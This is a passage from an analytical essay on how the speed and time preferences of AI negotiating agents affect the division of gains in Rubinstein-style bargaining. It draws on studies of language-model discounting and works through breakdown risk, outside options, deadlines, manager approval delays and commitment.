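The study is more informative about how easily a prompt changes the answers. Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, shifted by nearly the maximum amount. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction, while Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. The two responsive models made future-oriented choices when told to act as an AI agent. This is the closest the study comes to showing how a model represents an AI's own patience, and it is the opposite of what the impatience argument predicts.

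Small models give less stable results. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the extra money a model would get for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, needed less compensation for longer delays, which is the reverse of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more, as expected, though it hardly discounted short delays.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of a variant of Qwen3-4B that answers without extended reasoning. They first gave models a 27-question test widely used with people and fitted the answers to a hyperbolic curve, in which a delayed reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later. The human benchmark was a discount rate of about 0.013 per day, at which a reward loses half its value in 77 days.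 The models' rates were below 0.005, so the same loss would take more than 200 days. Asking the models to reason step by step made the 4-billion-parameter model less patient and the 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested whether the models' choices took a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and said the money had to arrive within a set period of one to five years. Only the six-month option could meet that deadline. The Qwen model still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models in this test, only the stronger commercial ones, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

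To find where the preference arises, the researchers copied internal activity from one run of the model into another and checked whether its choice changed. This and other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35 of the network. Adding a suitable pattern of activity at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, though stronger interventions made the text worse. At least in this model, an operator with access to the internals can adjust patience without changing how fast the model runs.

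The marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two, seems closer to real waiting. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran a version 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each step the agent received a message that another minute had passed, then either waited or ate. About 76% of the agents waited to the end, and half of the rest ate at the very start. The results depended heavily on the character the prompt assigned. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed both the ages and the descriptions of how much the agents liked sweets, nearly all the agents waited.

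### What hypothetical choices can show

None of these models waited for anything. In the marshmallow test, the minutes existed only in the text, and the whole episode could run as fast as the model produced its answers. In the money tests, the session ended once the model answered, with no payment or delay. The results show how a model chooses when it reads about a delay, but not whether it would accept a worse contract at 5 p.m. to avoid waiting until morning.

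In *EconEvals* the model also chose on someone else's behalf, so its answer may reflect what it thinks a typical user wants or interest rates it has read about. A rate near 5%, for example, could come from a textbook. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, which Fish and colleagues thought might reflect an allowance for the trouble of arranging a delayed payment. They use the scores mainly to rank models and leave open whether the interest rates themselves apply in other settings.

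A model's default choice for a user still matters for bargaining. An agent that sells fish or buys machine parts also acts for someone else, and it may fall back on such a default if nobody tells it how patient to be. At a discount rate of 5% per wall-clock year, a day's delay reduces the value of its payoff by 0.014%. An operator can also put a different discount factor in the prompt, or the agent can adopt the rate of the firm it represents. Neither rate needs to depend on how fast the agent thinks.

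Tests of what agents do over many steps would be better evidence than questionnaires. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites an experiment by Cedro and colleagues that had models trade waiting time against money and found that their preferences differed. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports 859 valid runs in which 16 models ran simulated businesses for a quarter of a year. The researchers tracked whether the agents bought protection against later shortfalls. In 136 cases where an agent had written down a demand forecast, they also checked whether it stocked what the forecast required. This design can reveal an agent that gives patient answers but then neglects the future. But a simulated quarter still passes at the speed of the agent's turns, so separating the two clocks would require an experiment that changes k while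 keeping the real delay fixed.

### How a fast AI changes the human's patience

The human's discount rate, r_H, can also change with the speed of the AI. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* that people made more impatient choices when dealing with an AI agent than with a human one. They attribute this to AI making people think of fast processing, which makes a delay seem longer.

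In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday with the help of either a human specialist or a chatbot, and everyone waited 20 seconds for a reply. They then chose between a rebate of $30 immediately and $35 in four weeks. Those with the chatbot took the $30 more often and reported that the four weeks felt further away. Anyone who takes the $30 only to get it sooner has a discount rate above 200% a year, far higher than those of the models in *EconEvals*.

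Li and colleagues then found that the effect disappeared when they described the AI as taking extra time to analyse the data, so people's belief that the AI was fast seems to have mattered. The effect appeared when participants had to wait 15 seconds for a reply, but not when the reply came at once. It also disappeared when participants were given the date of a delayed rebate, such as October 17, instead of being told "one month".

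The same distortion led participants with an AI to lean towards longer arrangements when the payments were a benefit. Given a choice between nine and fifteen weeks of food assistance, they leaned towards fifteen, although it paid less per week. With car loans, they leaned towards shorter terms and higher monthly payments. Customers of LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, also took shorter car loans than the industry average in late 2022. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who use such a site may differ from other borrowers in ways that credit scores don't capture.

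A slower sense of time can make people either more or less patient, which is another reason to doubt that a fast AI must be impatient. Errmann, Seo and colleagues, in *Slowing Time, Shaping the Future*, found that mindfulness, a calm attention to the present, made consumers more willing to wait for a larger reward. Time seemed to pass more slowly for them, and they felt they had plenty of it. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, the delay before the reward seemed longer.

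Li and colleagues' experiments tested consumers taking advice from an AI, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for a sales representative bargaining against one. But the conditions that produced it are common in negotiation. A model like Astra may need 40 seconds to reason about an offer, while the person waiting expects a computer to be quick. If the wait makes that person more eager to settle today, r_H rises and their bargaining position weakens. Discount rates measured when humans bargain with each other may therefore be too low, and a firm that wants to estimate r_H should observe people while they deal with the AI.

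## Calculating how the gains are divided

We can calculate a price from each side's discount rate and the delays between offers. In the machine-part example, the AI seller's minimum price is $600, and the seller and the human buyer have a surplus of $400 to divide.

Rubinstein solved the alternating-offers game in 1982. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) derives the solution from two equations, one for each party's choice between accepting an offer and refusing it.

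### Rubinstein's two equations

Suppose for now that each refusal reduces the value of what the AI eventually gets by 10% and what the human buyer gets by 20%, so δ_A is 0.9 and δ_H is 0.8. Let x be the AI's share of the surplus when the AI makes the offer, and y the human's share when the human makes it.

When the AI makes an offer, the human can take 1 − x now, or refuse and get y after a delay. Getting y later is worth δ_H·y now. The human would refuse anything less than that, and the AI has no reason to offer more, so

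1 − x = δ_H·y

When the human makes the offer, the AI compares 1 − y now with x after a delay. The same reasoning gives

1 − y = δ_A·x

The second equation says that y = 1 − δ_A·x. Substituting this into the first and solving for x gives the AI's share when it proposes:

x = (1 − δ_H) / (1 − δ_A·δ_H)

In the example, x is 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%. The AI asks for $885.71, which is $285.71 above its minimum. The buyer gains $114.29 and accepts, because refusing would bring $142.86 one round later, which is worth 80% as much now, or $114.29.

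The AI could ask for more, but the buyer would refuse and make a counteroffer that gives the AI $257.14 one round later, which is worth $231.43 now. Both parties can foresee this, so they agree at once. The proposer offers the other side exactly what refusing would be worth to it, and keeps the part of the surplus that the delay would have destroyed.

The side that makes the first offer gets more, because it keeps the value that a delay would have destroyed. The AI gets $285.71 if it makes the opening offer and $257.14 if the buyer does. This advantage shrinks as the delays get shorter, because a shorter delay destroys less.

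| Length of each delay | AI's gain if it goes first | AI's gain if the buyer goes first |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $286 | $257 |
| Half as long | $279 | $264 |
| One tenth as long | $273 | $270 |
| Close to zero | $272 | $272 |

The division stays uneven however short the delay, because the buyer loses slightly more than twice as much from it as the AI does, and that ratio determines the shares. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2002), in *Book Review of "Bargaining Theory with Applications" (Muthoo, 1999)*, state the general result that as the interval between offers tends to zero, the shares depend only on the relative size of the two discount rates.

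The formula works only if delay leaves at least one party worse off. If neither party loses anything by waiting, both discount factors equal 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, parties who lose nothing by haggling can each keep demanding the best terms for themselves, and the talks will probably end in deadlock.

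### Why there is only one answer

The two equations assume that each party makes the same offer every time its turn comes. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that there are no other equilibria, even when the parties can react to earlier offers in more complicated ways. The proof works by narrowing the range of what each party could get.

The calculation starts by supposing that the AI might gain the whole $400 when it goes first. When the buyer goes first, the AI will accept $360, since it can't get more than 90% of $400 by refusing. The buyer can therefore be sure of at least $40 when going first, and when the AI goes first, the buyer will refuse any offer worth less than 80% of that, or $32. This limits the AI's gain to $368. Repeating the argument from $368 lowers the limit to $344.96, and each repetition removes 28% of the remaining distance to $285.71.

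The same argument also gives the AI's minimum gain. If the AI might gain nothing as proposer, the buyer can gain at most $400 when it proposes, and the AI can settle any game it opens by offering $320. The AI's minimum is therefore $80. Repeating the argument raises it to $137.60 and then towards $285.71. The maximum and minimum both converge to this figure, which matches the formula. *Bargaining and Markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990), which is free to read online, contains detailed proofs.

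### When one side takes longer than the other

The standard model spaces all offers evenly and assumes that each party responds to an offer immediately. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein first allow offers at any increasing sequence of times, but then space them evenly. Even spacing poorly describes a negotiation in which one side needs an hour to draft an offer and the other needs 36 seconds. Muthoo (1999), in *Procedures*, a textbook chapter on the rules of bargaining, warns that who makes offers, and when, can significantly change the outcome.

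Unequal delays require only a small change to the model. If the AI refuses an offer, it has to prepare a counteroffer, and the human has to read and answer it. The AI's rejection delay, D_A, is therefore the AI's preparation time plus the human's answering time. The human's rejection delay, D_H, is the human's preparation time plus the AI's answering time. The discount factors become

δ_A = e^(−r_A·D_A) and δ_H = e^(−r_H·D_H)

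Rubinstein's two equations still hold, because each of them compares an offer on the table with what the same party would get from its own counteroffer. When a delay is short, r·D is a small number, and e^(−r·D) is very close to 1 − r·D. The top of Rubinstein's formula, 1 − δ_H, is then about r_H·D_H, and the bottom, 1 − δ_A·δ_H, is about r_H·D_H + r_A·D_A. So for short delays,

AI's share ≈ r_H·D_H / (r_H·D_H + r_A·D_A)

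r_H·D_H is the fraction of their payoff that the human loses by refusing an offer, and r_A·D_A is the fraction that the AI loses. The AI's share therefore depends on how much of the total loss falls on the human.

The AI benefits from preparing quickly because this shortens D_A, but answering quickly hurts it by shortening D_H, so that the human loses little by refusing an offer. Most discussions of fast AI do not distinguish between these two kinds of speed.

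The formula does not include the AI's loss from waiting while the human spends an hour on a counteroffer, which may be large if the AI is impatient. The human can't use this loss as a threat, because the AI only has to offer slightly more than refusing is worth to the human. The human then does better to accept, however much the AI would have lost by waiting.

Answering slowly improves the AI's terms only if something outside its control causes the delay, such as a rule that someone has to sign off on every acceptance. A deliberate delay doesn't help, because the AI does better to accept a good offer as soon as it arrives, and the human knows this. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein raise a similar doubt about the standard model, asking why a party that has just refused an offer would wait a full period before making its own. Rosenkranz and Schmitz report that if a party can choose to make the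 other wait before its counteroffer, the game can have several equilibria, including wasteful ones.

### Six cases for an AI 100 times faster

Suppose k is 100 and a human needs an hour for any step that takes time, so the AI needs 36 seconds. Both have an underlying discount rate of 5% a year. Per wall-clock year, r_A is 5% if the AI discounts by wall-clock time and 500% if it discounts by its own clock.

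| What takes time | D_H | D_A | AI's share, own clock | AI's share, wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and answering | 60.6 minutes | 60.6 minutes | 1% | 50% |
| Only preparing | 60 minutes | 36 seconds | 50% | 99% |
| Only answering | 36 seconds | 60 minutes | 0.01% | 1% |

When preparing and answering an offer both take time, the delay after each rejection is the same whichever side rejects, because it always includes one slow human step and one fast AI step. The AI's speed therefore shortens the negotiation without favouring either side, and only the discount rates can make the shares unequal. If the AI runs 100 times as fast as the human and discounts on its own clock, it is 100 times as impatient and gets 1/101 of the gains, whereas it gets half if it discounts by the wall clock.

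When the parties exchange long contracts with the changes marked, preparation may be the only slow step, because a glance is enough to see whether the changes are acceptable. After refusing a draft, the human needs an hour to prepare a new one, while the AI needs 36 seconds. If both discount by the wall clock, the AI gets 99% of the surplus, because the human's refusal causes a delay 100 times as long as the AI's. If the AI instead discounts by its own clock, it discounts the surplus as much over 36 seconds as the human does over an hour, and they split it evenly.

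Answering an offer may be the only slow step when either side can name a price in a moment but the other has to check it with colleagues. A human who refuses an offer gets the AI's answer to a counteroffer within 36 seconds, while an AI that refuses waits an hour for the human's answer. If both are equally impatient by the wall clock, the AI loses 100 times as much as the human by refusing and gets 1% of the $400. If the AI's impatience instead follows its own clock, it is also 100 times as impatient per hour, so it loses 10,000 times as much and gets 0.01%, or 4 cents.

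Approval latency puts an AI in this last position. If the AI bargains, for example over its budget, with the person whose permission it needs, the time it waits for permission is that person's answering time and counts towards D_A.

The three shares in the table are 1/(k + 1), one half and 1/(k² + 1) on the AI's own clock, and one half, k/(k + 1) and 1/(k + 1) by the wall clock. At k = 18, the typing-based figure for Astra, the shares are about 5%, 50% and 0.3% on the AI's own clock, and 50%, 95% and 5% by the wall clock.

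Speed can therefore leave the AI with very little, put it level with the human or give it nearly everything. People who expect a fast AI to bargain desperately have the top left case in mind. In *EconEvals*, though, language models chose as if they discounted by wall-clock time. If they also do so when bargaining, the right-hand column fits current systems better, and the AI's share depends mostly on which step is slow.

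An example from Muthoo's introduction shows how strong the own-clock effect is even at modest speeds. A seller would take £50,000 for a house, and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. They can exchange one offer a day. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle at £60,000. If the buyer is desperate for somewhere to live and the seller is in no hurry, Muthoo puts the price at £69,000. By the short-delay formula, that price requires a buyer 19 times as impatient as the seller. An AI buyer with k = 18 that discounted on its own clock would pay about £68,950 without being desperate in any ordinary sense.

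### The supplier's contract

The same formula works with measured times. For the supplier's contract, the agent's rejection delay is 40 minutes, made up of 10 to prepare a counteroffer and 30 for the supplier's representative to answer it. The representative's rejection delay is 61 minutes, made up of 60 to prepare a counteroffer and 1 for the agent to answer it. If both sides have the same wall-clock discount rate, the agent gets 61/(61 + 40), or about 60%, of the gains.

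The manager's approval, which takes a day, changes the result, and it matters what the manager has to approve.

| What the manager approves | D_H | D_A | AI's share, wall clock | AI's share, own clock, k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 minutes | 40 minutes | 60% | 8% |
| Counteroffers | 61 minutes | 1,480 minutes | 4% | 0.2% |
| Counteroffers and acceptances | 1,501 minutes | 1,480 minutes | 50% | 5% |

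If the agent needs approval only for its counteroffers, it can accept the supplier's terms in a minute but needs a day to propose its own. The agent's share drops from 60% to 4%, even though it is as quick and as patient as before. If the manager also has to approve acceptances, the supplier must also wait a day after refusing an offer, and the shares become nearly equal again.

In each row, the AI's share is much smaller if it discounts on its own clock. But the manager's approval rule has a surprisingly large effect on a patient agent, given that a day's wait reduces such an agent's payoff by only 0.014%. These small losses produce a lopsided division because the formula depends on their ratio, and the supplier's loss from an hour's delay is even smaller.

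### When delays are long

The short-delay formula becomes inaccurate if one party loses a large part of its payoff in each round. That happens to an AI with k = 1,000 that discounts at 5% per year of its own time. Suppose each rejection delay lasts a day. Then

δ_A = e^(−50/365) = 0.87198

δ_H = e^(−0.05/365) = 0.999863

x = (1 − 0.999863) / (1 − 0.87198 × 0.999863) = 0.00107

The AI gets about 0.1% of the surplus. On the machine part, that is 43 cents if the AI makes the first offer and 37 cents if the buyer does. The short-delay formula gives 40 cents, which is accurate enough for most purposes because a 3-cent difference is too small to affect policy design.

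With delays of a week, the AI gets 62 cents if it goes first and 24 cents if it doesn't. Going first more than doubles its payoff because a refusal reduces that payoff by 62%, but the buyer still gets more than 99.8% of the surplus either way. If the AI instead discounts by the wall clock, it gets $200.01 when it goes first with daily rounds.

An operator can cause the same damage with a prompt. Suppose the manufacturer, like the buyer, loses 5% a year from delay, but instructs its agent to discount by 5% per round. The agent's strategic patience is now far lower than the firm's economic patience. With daily rounds, δ_A is 0.95 and the agent gets 0.27% of the surplus under the formula, or $1.09. The instruction costs the firm almost $199, assuming the agent follows it and the buyer knows about it.

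### The weighted Nash solution

In 1950, John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should satisfy, rather than modelling the offers. The only agreement that meets them is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. If the buyer and the AI split the $400 evenly, the product is 200 × 200 = 40,000, compared with 300 × 100 = 30,000 if one gets $300 and the other $100.

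The weighted version of Nash's solution raises each gain to a power that represents the party's bargaining strength. If the AI's weight is w_A and the human's is w_H, the parties choose the share x that maximises

x^(w_A) · (1 − x)^(w_H)

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives w_A/x = w_H/(1 − x), so x = w_A/(w_A + w_H). With weights of 1/(r_A·D_A) for the AI and 1/(r_H·D_H) for the human, this is the short-delay formula. A party's weight is therefore the inverse of what it loses by refusing an offer. In the survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, where the delays are equal, the weights are 1/r_A and 1/r_H.

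*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the result of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that the talks will break down. An analyst can therefore use Nash's solution as a shortcut, calculating the weights from the delays and discount rates and then applying them to deals more complicated than dividing a sum of money.

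One such complication is that an extra dollar may be worth less to a party that already has many. Suppose the human values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much, while the AI, which represents a large firm, values every dollar equally. If the weights are equal, the parties maximise x·√(1 − x), where x is the AI's share of the surplus. The AI gets two thirds, or $267, even though the two sides are equally patient.

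Rubinstein's equations give the same answer. If a delay reduces the value of the human's payoff by 1%, the human would give up about 2% of the money to avoid it, and so bargains like someone who values every dollar equally but has twice the discount rate. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the same choices between dated payments can fit many different discount factors, depending on how one measures the value of money. Tests in which a model chooses between $100 now and $105 in a year therefore measure a mixture of patience and attitude to money. The bargaining result depends only on this mixture, provided that the sums are similar.

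### When delay costs a fixed sum

The calculations so far apply when delay reduces the payoff by a percentage. Some delays instead cause a fixed loss, regardless of how good the deal is. For example, the human may be losing an hour's wages, and the AI may be putting off other work. The division then changes much more abruptly.

C_A and C_H are the costs to the AI and the human of refusing an offer, as fractions of the surplus. Rubinstein's equations become 1 − x = y − C_H and 1 − y = x − C_A. Under the first, x + y equals 1 + C_H, and under the second it equals 1 + C_A. Both can hold only if the costs are equal, so with unequal costs the parties can't both be indifferent between accepting and refusing. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, the party that goes first then gets the whole surplus if its cost is lower, and only an amount equal to the other party's cost if its own is higher.

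Suppose each round of the machine-part negotiation lasts an hour and costs the buyer $20. Waiting costs the AI 2 cents in lost work per hour of its own time. At k = 500, it loses $10 an hour and takes all $400. At k = 2,000, it loses $40 an hour and gets $20 if it goes first, or nothing if the buyer does. The outcome changes at k = 1,000, where the two costs are equal. There, the model allows many divisions, and in some equilibria the parties refuse offers before they agree.

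The example shows that the kind of cost the AI incurs by waiting matters, although a real buyer is unlikely to give up everything because an hour costs $20 instead of $19. An agent that can do other work during the wait has almost no fixed cost, which would give it a strong position against a salaried negotiator. An agent that has to sit idle may lose that position if it becomes faster.

### What the formula assumes

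The model assumes that each party knows the other's preferences and delays. If they are uncertain about each other, they may no longer agree immediately. For example, a human buyer may not know whether an AI discounts on its own clock, and the difference could be worth $199.60. The buyer might make a low offer to find out. A patient AI could refuse it and wait, but an impatient one could not do so for long. Muthoo's introduction similarly describes strikes and other costly delays as ways to prove something the other side can't observe. If a paused agent loses nothing by waiting a week, it can easily hold out.

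The calculation treats the surplus as fixed apart from the cost of delay, so it leaves out any value a fast AI adds by preparing, such as cheaper delivery terms. An AI that raised the surplus from $400 to $500 and got half would receive $250, while one that got 60% of the original surplus would receive $240.

The parties also take strict turns, whereas a real AI might send several offers before a person has finished reading the first. When only one side can make offers, that side has all the bargaining power, and a very fast AI could come close to this if the human only has time to say yes or no. Rosenkranz and Schmitz list other rule changes, such as allowing parties to make simultaneous offers or withdraw offers, that can produce several equilibria and wasteful delays.

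The formula assumes that neither party can leave. In practice, the buyer may have a quote from another manufacturer, the talks may collapse, or a deadline may end them, and each possibility requires a correction.

The formula also requires exactly two parties. Shaked's three-party example shows that any division can be an equilibrium if a payoff keeps at least half its value from one round to the next. In the supplier's contract, the agent and its manager count as one party because they want the same thing. If the manager had separate aims and could veto the deal, the formula would not apply.

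A less obvious assumption is that the parties can divide the surplus as finely as they like. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if they have to split a dollar into whole cents, and both discount factors are equal and above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. This is a serious problem for fast bargaining, because short rounds make the discount factors very close to 1. The seller who announced that it would never take less than $240 was bluffing when the discount factor was 0.9. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, an hour's delay costs the seller only about a seventh of a cent. If the buyer offers $239.99, the seller does better to refuse and wait for $240, so the threat is now believable. Any division of the $400 surplus can be an equilibrium whenever each delay is shorter than about four and a half hours.

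Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein didn't think the problem was usually important, because they judged that people treat money as more finely divisible than patience. Someone who notices a cent may not distinguish a discount factor of 0.999994 from 0.999995. A program can easily distinguish them, so their argument is weaker for AI agents. Allowing prices in thousandths of a cent would restore the unique answer, but few invoices use them. For quick, small purchases by patient agents, the parties may follow a convention such as splitting the difference.

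Finally, the formula assumes exponential discounting, in which a day's delay always takes the same percentage off a payoff. *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining* (Kodritsch, 2012) shows that, without this assumption, there is still only one equilibrium, with immediate agreement, if each party dislikes a delay that starts now at least as much as a later delay of the same length. The hyperbolic curve that Rios-Sialer and colleagues fitted to the answers of people and models meets this condition. The outcome depends on the discount factor for a single round, and Kodritsch warns that estimates from longer delays can therefore mislead. The rates from *EconEvals* came from delays of a month to five years, while a round of bargaining may last an hour.

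The result changes if a party minds a delay that starts soon more than one that starts now. In Kodritsch's example, Od and Eve divide a dollar. Eve loses 1% if they agree one round later, but an agreement two rounds away is worthless to her. Rubinstein's formula gives her 90 cents. In another equilibrium, Od demands the whole dollar and Eve accepts. She expects that if she refuses, she will hold out for too much in the next round, and the agreement will come too late to be worth anything to her now. She can't prevent this, because by the next round a further one-round delay will again cost her only 1%.

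Kodritsch suggests that such preferences could arise when negotiators hand over to successors they only partly care about. A firm that replaces its agent during a long negotiation might create a similar situation if each version of the agent cared mainly about results during its own service. An agent that adopts the firm's interests and discount rate would avoid the problem.

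## Adjusting for breakdown, outside options, deadlines and commitments

If the speed ratio is 1,000 and the impatience of the AI selling the machine part follows its own clock, the AI gets about 40 cents of the $400 surplus. Breakdown risk, outside options, deadlines, commitments and private information can all change that figure, some by a factor of hundreds.

### Breakdown risk

Talks sometimes end for reasons that neither side controls. The buyer's firm may cancel the project, or a new regulation may forbid the sale. Let λ be the rate of such breakdowns per wall-clock year. If talks break down, both sides lose their whole gain from the deal. The rate λ is the same for both sides, however fast each one thinks.

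In their 1986 article, Binmore and colleagues treated impatience and the risk of breakdown as separate reasons to settle. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues combines them, and the result is simple: add λ to each party's discount rate. If the rejection delays are short and equal, and a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing,

AI's share = (r_H + λ) / (r_A + r_H + 2λ)

For the AI with k = 1,000, r_A is 50 per year and r_H is 0.05.

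| Average time until a breakdown | λ per year | AI's share | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.1% | $0.40 |
| One year | 1 | 2% | $8 |
| One month | 12 | 16% | $65 |
| One week | 50 | 33% | $133 |
| One day | 365 | 47% | $187 |

Without breakdowns, the AI loses 1,000 times as much as the buyer from each day of delay. With a breakdown rate λ of 50 a year, the AI loses at a rate of 100 a year and the buyer at 50.05, so the ratio falls to about two. The risk of breakdown helps the AI by bringing the buyer's eagerness to settle closer to its own, even though they settle at once and so never face that risk.

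Breakdown risk doesn't offset unequal delays. In the supplier's contract, an agent that needs a day's approval for its counteroffers gets 4% if it is patient and 0.2% if it discounts on its own clock at k = 18. Breakdown risk of λ = 50 raises the 0.2% to about 4% but can't raise it much further, because the agent still takes a day to reply while the supplier takes an hour.

A party may have something to fall back on after a breakdown. If the AI could sell the part for scrap at $700 after the talks collapsed, it would gain $100. An impatient AI gives that $100 little weight because the collapse may be a week away. The survey's formula multiplies the fallback by λ/(λ + r_A), which makes it worth $50 here. The parties divide the remaining $350 in the same proportions as before, so the AI's gain rises from $133 to $167.

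When the breakdown rate λ is much larger than both discount rates, the split depends mainly on each side's attitude to risk and hardly at all on patience. Suppose the human's utility is the square root of the money they receive, while the AI is told to maximise expected profit. The human would be averse to risking a breakdown and the AI would be neutral, so the AI would get two thirds of the surplus, however impatient it was.

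The risk of breakdown may depend on the number of refusals instead of the number of days, as when a buyer walks out after being refused too often. If each refusal has a 1% chance of ending the talks and each round lasts an hour, the impatient AI gets 39%. This risk builds up faster when offers come faster, so an AI that sends twenty proposals in an afternoon may itself create the danger.

To estimate λ, a firm can divide the number of past negotiations that outside events ended by the total time it spent negotiating. Three collapses in 300 days of negotiating give a λ of about 3.7 per year. The firm should count only events that made both sides lose the deal. A supplier that withdraws its quote because it has found a better customer has lost nothing, so that risk belongs only in the AI's discount rate.

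### Outside options

An outside option is a deal that a party can get elsewhere by leaving the talks. The survey reports a result by Binmore, Shaked and John Sutton that an outside option affects a party's terms only if it is better than what the party would get by staying.

Suppose the AI is as patient as the buyer, so they would split the surplus equally and settle at $800. The buyer then finds an equivalent part elsewhere for $850. Buying it would gain the buyer $150, less than the $200 from settling with the AI, so the threat to leave isn't credible and the price stays at $800. If the rival charges $750 instead, the buyer would gain more by leaving, so the AI has to match that price and its own gain falls to $150.

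Economists who model wage negotiations often use a different rule, which gives each side the value of its outside option and splits the rest. Under that rule, even the $850 quote would lower the price, to $725. The survey rejects this rule unless the parties are forced to leave, as in a breakdown, rather than choosing to.

A party in a weak position gains most from an outside option. The impatient AI expects to gain only 40 cents, so if a second buyer will pay $650 immediately, its gain rises to $50. If the second deal took a week to close, however, the AI would value that $50 at only $19.

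Speed also helps an AI find alternatives. While one buyer spends 30 minutes considering an offer, an agent that needs 40 seconds per message can write to 45 others, while a person who needs eight minutes per message can write to three. Competition among buyers can push the price up to about the second-highest valuation. If valuations are spread evenly between $600 and $1,000, the second-highest averages $800 among three buyers and $983 among 45.

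Whether a second buyer raises the price depends on how the AI deals with the buyers. Suppose one buyer values the part at $1,000 and another at $950. In one model in the survey, the seller announces a price to both buyers, and if they refuse, they make counteroffers at the same time. When delays are short, the part sells for about $950. In another model, the seller telephones one buyer at a time and can hang up and call the other. The price is then about $800, the same as if there were no second buyer. The second buyer, bargaining alone, would pay only about $775, so the seller would lose by switching. An AI that can run many conversations at once therefore gets a higher price from competition only if it collects the competing offers together.

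The result about weak options assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep that party from leaving. Shaked considered very fast markets, in which people make binding deals by telephone and a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. That party can then present its offer as final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer predicts a single price. An AI that can close a deal elsewhere in seconds is in such a market.

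### Deadlines

A deadline gives great power to whoever can make the last offer. If the other side has no time to make a counteroffer, it must accept or get nothing, so in theory it will accept even a tiny share.

The slower party can make the last useful offer before a deadline because the faster party needs less time to answer it. An offer is useful only if the other side still has time to accept it. Suppose that the supplier's quote expires at 5 p.m. The representative needs 30 minutes to answer, so the agent's last useful offer has to arrive by 4.30. The agent answers in one minute, so the representative can send a previously drafted offer as late as 4.59.

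A rule that the manager must take a day to approve every acceptance would reverse this. The representative's last useful offer would have to arrive by the previous afternoon. At 4.30 on the final day, the agent could send a draft that the manager had already approved. If both sides can accept with a click, the advantage goes to whoever can time an offer more precisely, which is probably the AI.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, tested how much a bargainer gains from being able to make a final offer. Pairs of people divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. In each pair, only the proposer made offers, and after each refusal the proposer had to offer more or give up. Without a deadline, a purely selfish responder should keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer one token.

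| Condition | Responder's share in theory | Average share in agreements | Games without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 20% |
| One minute | 1 | 10.5 | 22% |

The deadline moved the division in the direction expected, but by only about two tokens in the three-minute games and three in the one-minute games, not the predicted 23. Proposers used time strategically. In the one-minute games, 87.5% of agreements came in the last ten seconds. Letting proposers turn to a second responder after failing with the first increased their advantage. With two responders and a three-minute deadline, the accepted offer averaged 8.5 tokens, falling to 7.1 in the last five games as players gained experience.

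An AI that tries to win the whole surplus with a last-second offer will therefore probably get less, and it may miss the deadline. In tests by Sehgal and colleagues, copies of GPT-5.1 mostly failed to reach a deal when they had to track the time themselves.

A distant deadline also does little to help an impatient party. If the AI with k = 1,000 could make a final offer in 30 days, the $400 it hoped to win would be worth $6.57 to it today, so the buyer could settle immediately for that amount. An hour before the deadline, waiting would reduce the value of the $400 to the AI by less than 1%. A firm can judge whether a deadline matters by checking that nobody can extend it, working out the latest time at which each side could make an offer that the other could still accept, and comparing the wait until then with how long the AI can wait before losing much of what it hopes to win.

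### Commitment by being slow

In bargaining, a commitment is an action that prevents a party from accepting worse terms later. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book. Union officials want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. Management now knows that the officials would lose their jobs if they conceded.

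Being out of reach can have the same effect. Suppose that the buyer offers $650 at 6 p.m. on Friday and then switches off the phone until 8 a.m. on Monday. For 62 hours, nobody can persuade the buyer to pay more. The AI with k = 1,000 would discount its payoff by about 30% over that time, so it accepts the $50 gain unless it expects to gain more than $71 on Monday. An AI that discounts by the wall clock at 5% a year would wait for any gain above $50.02.

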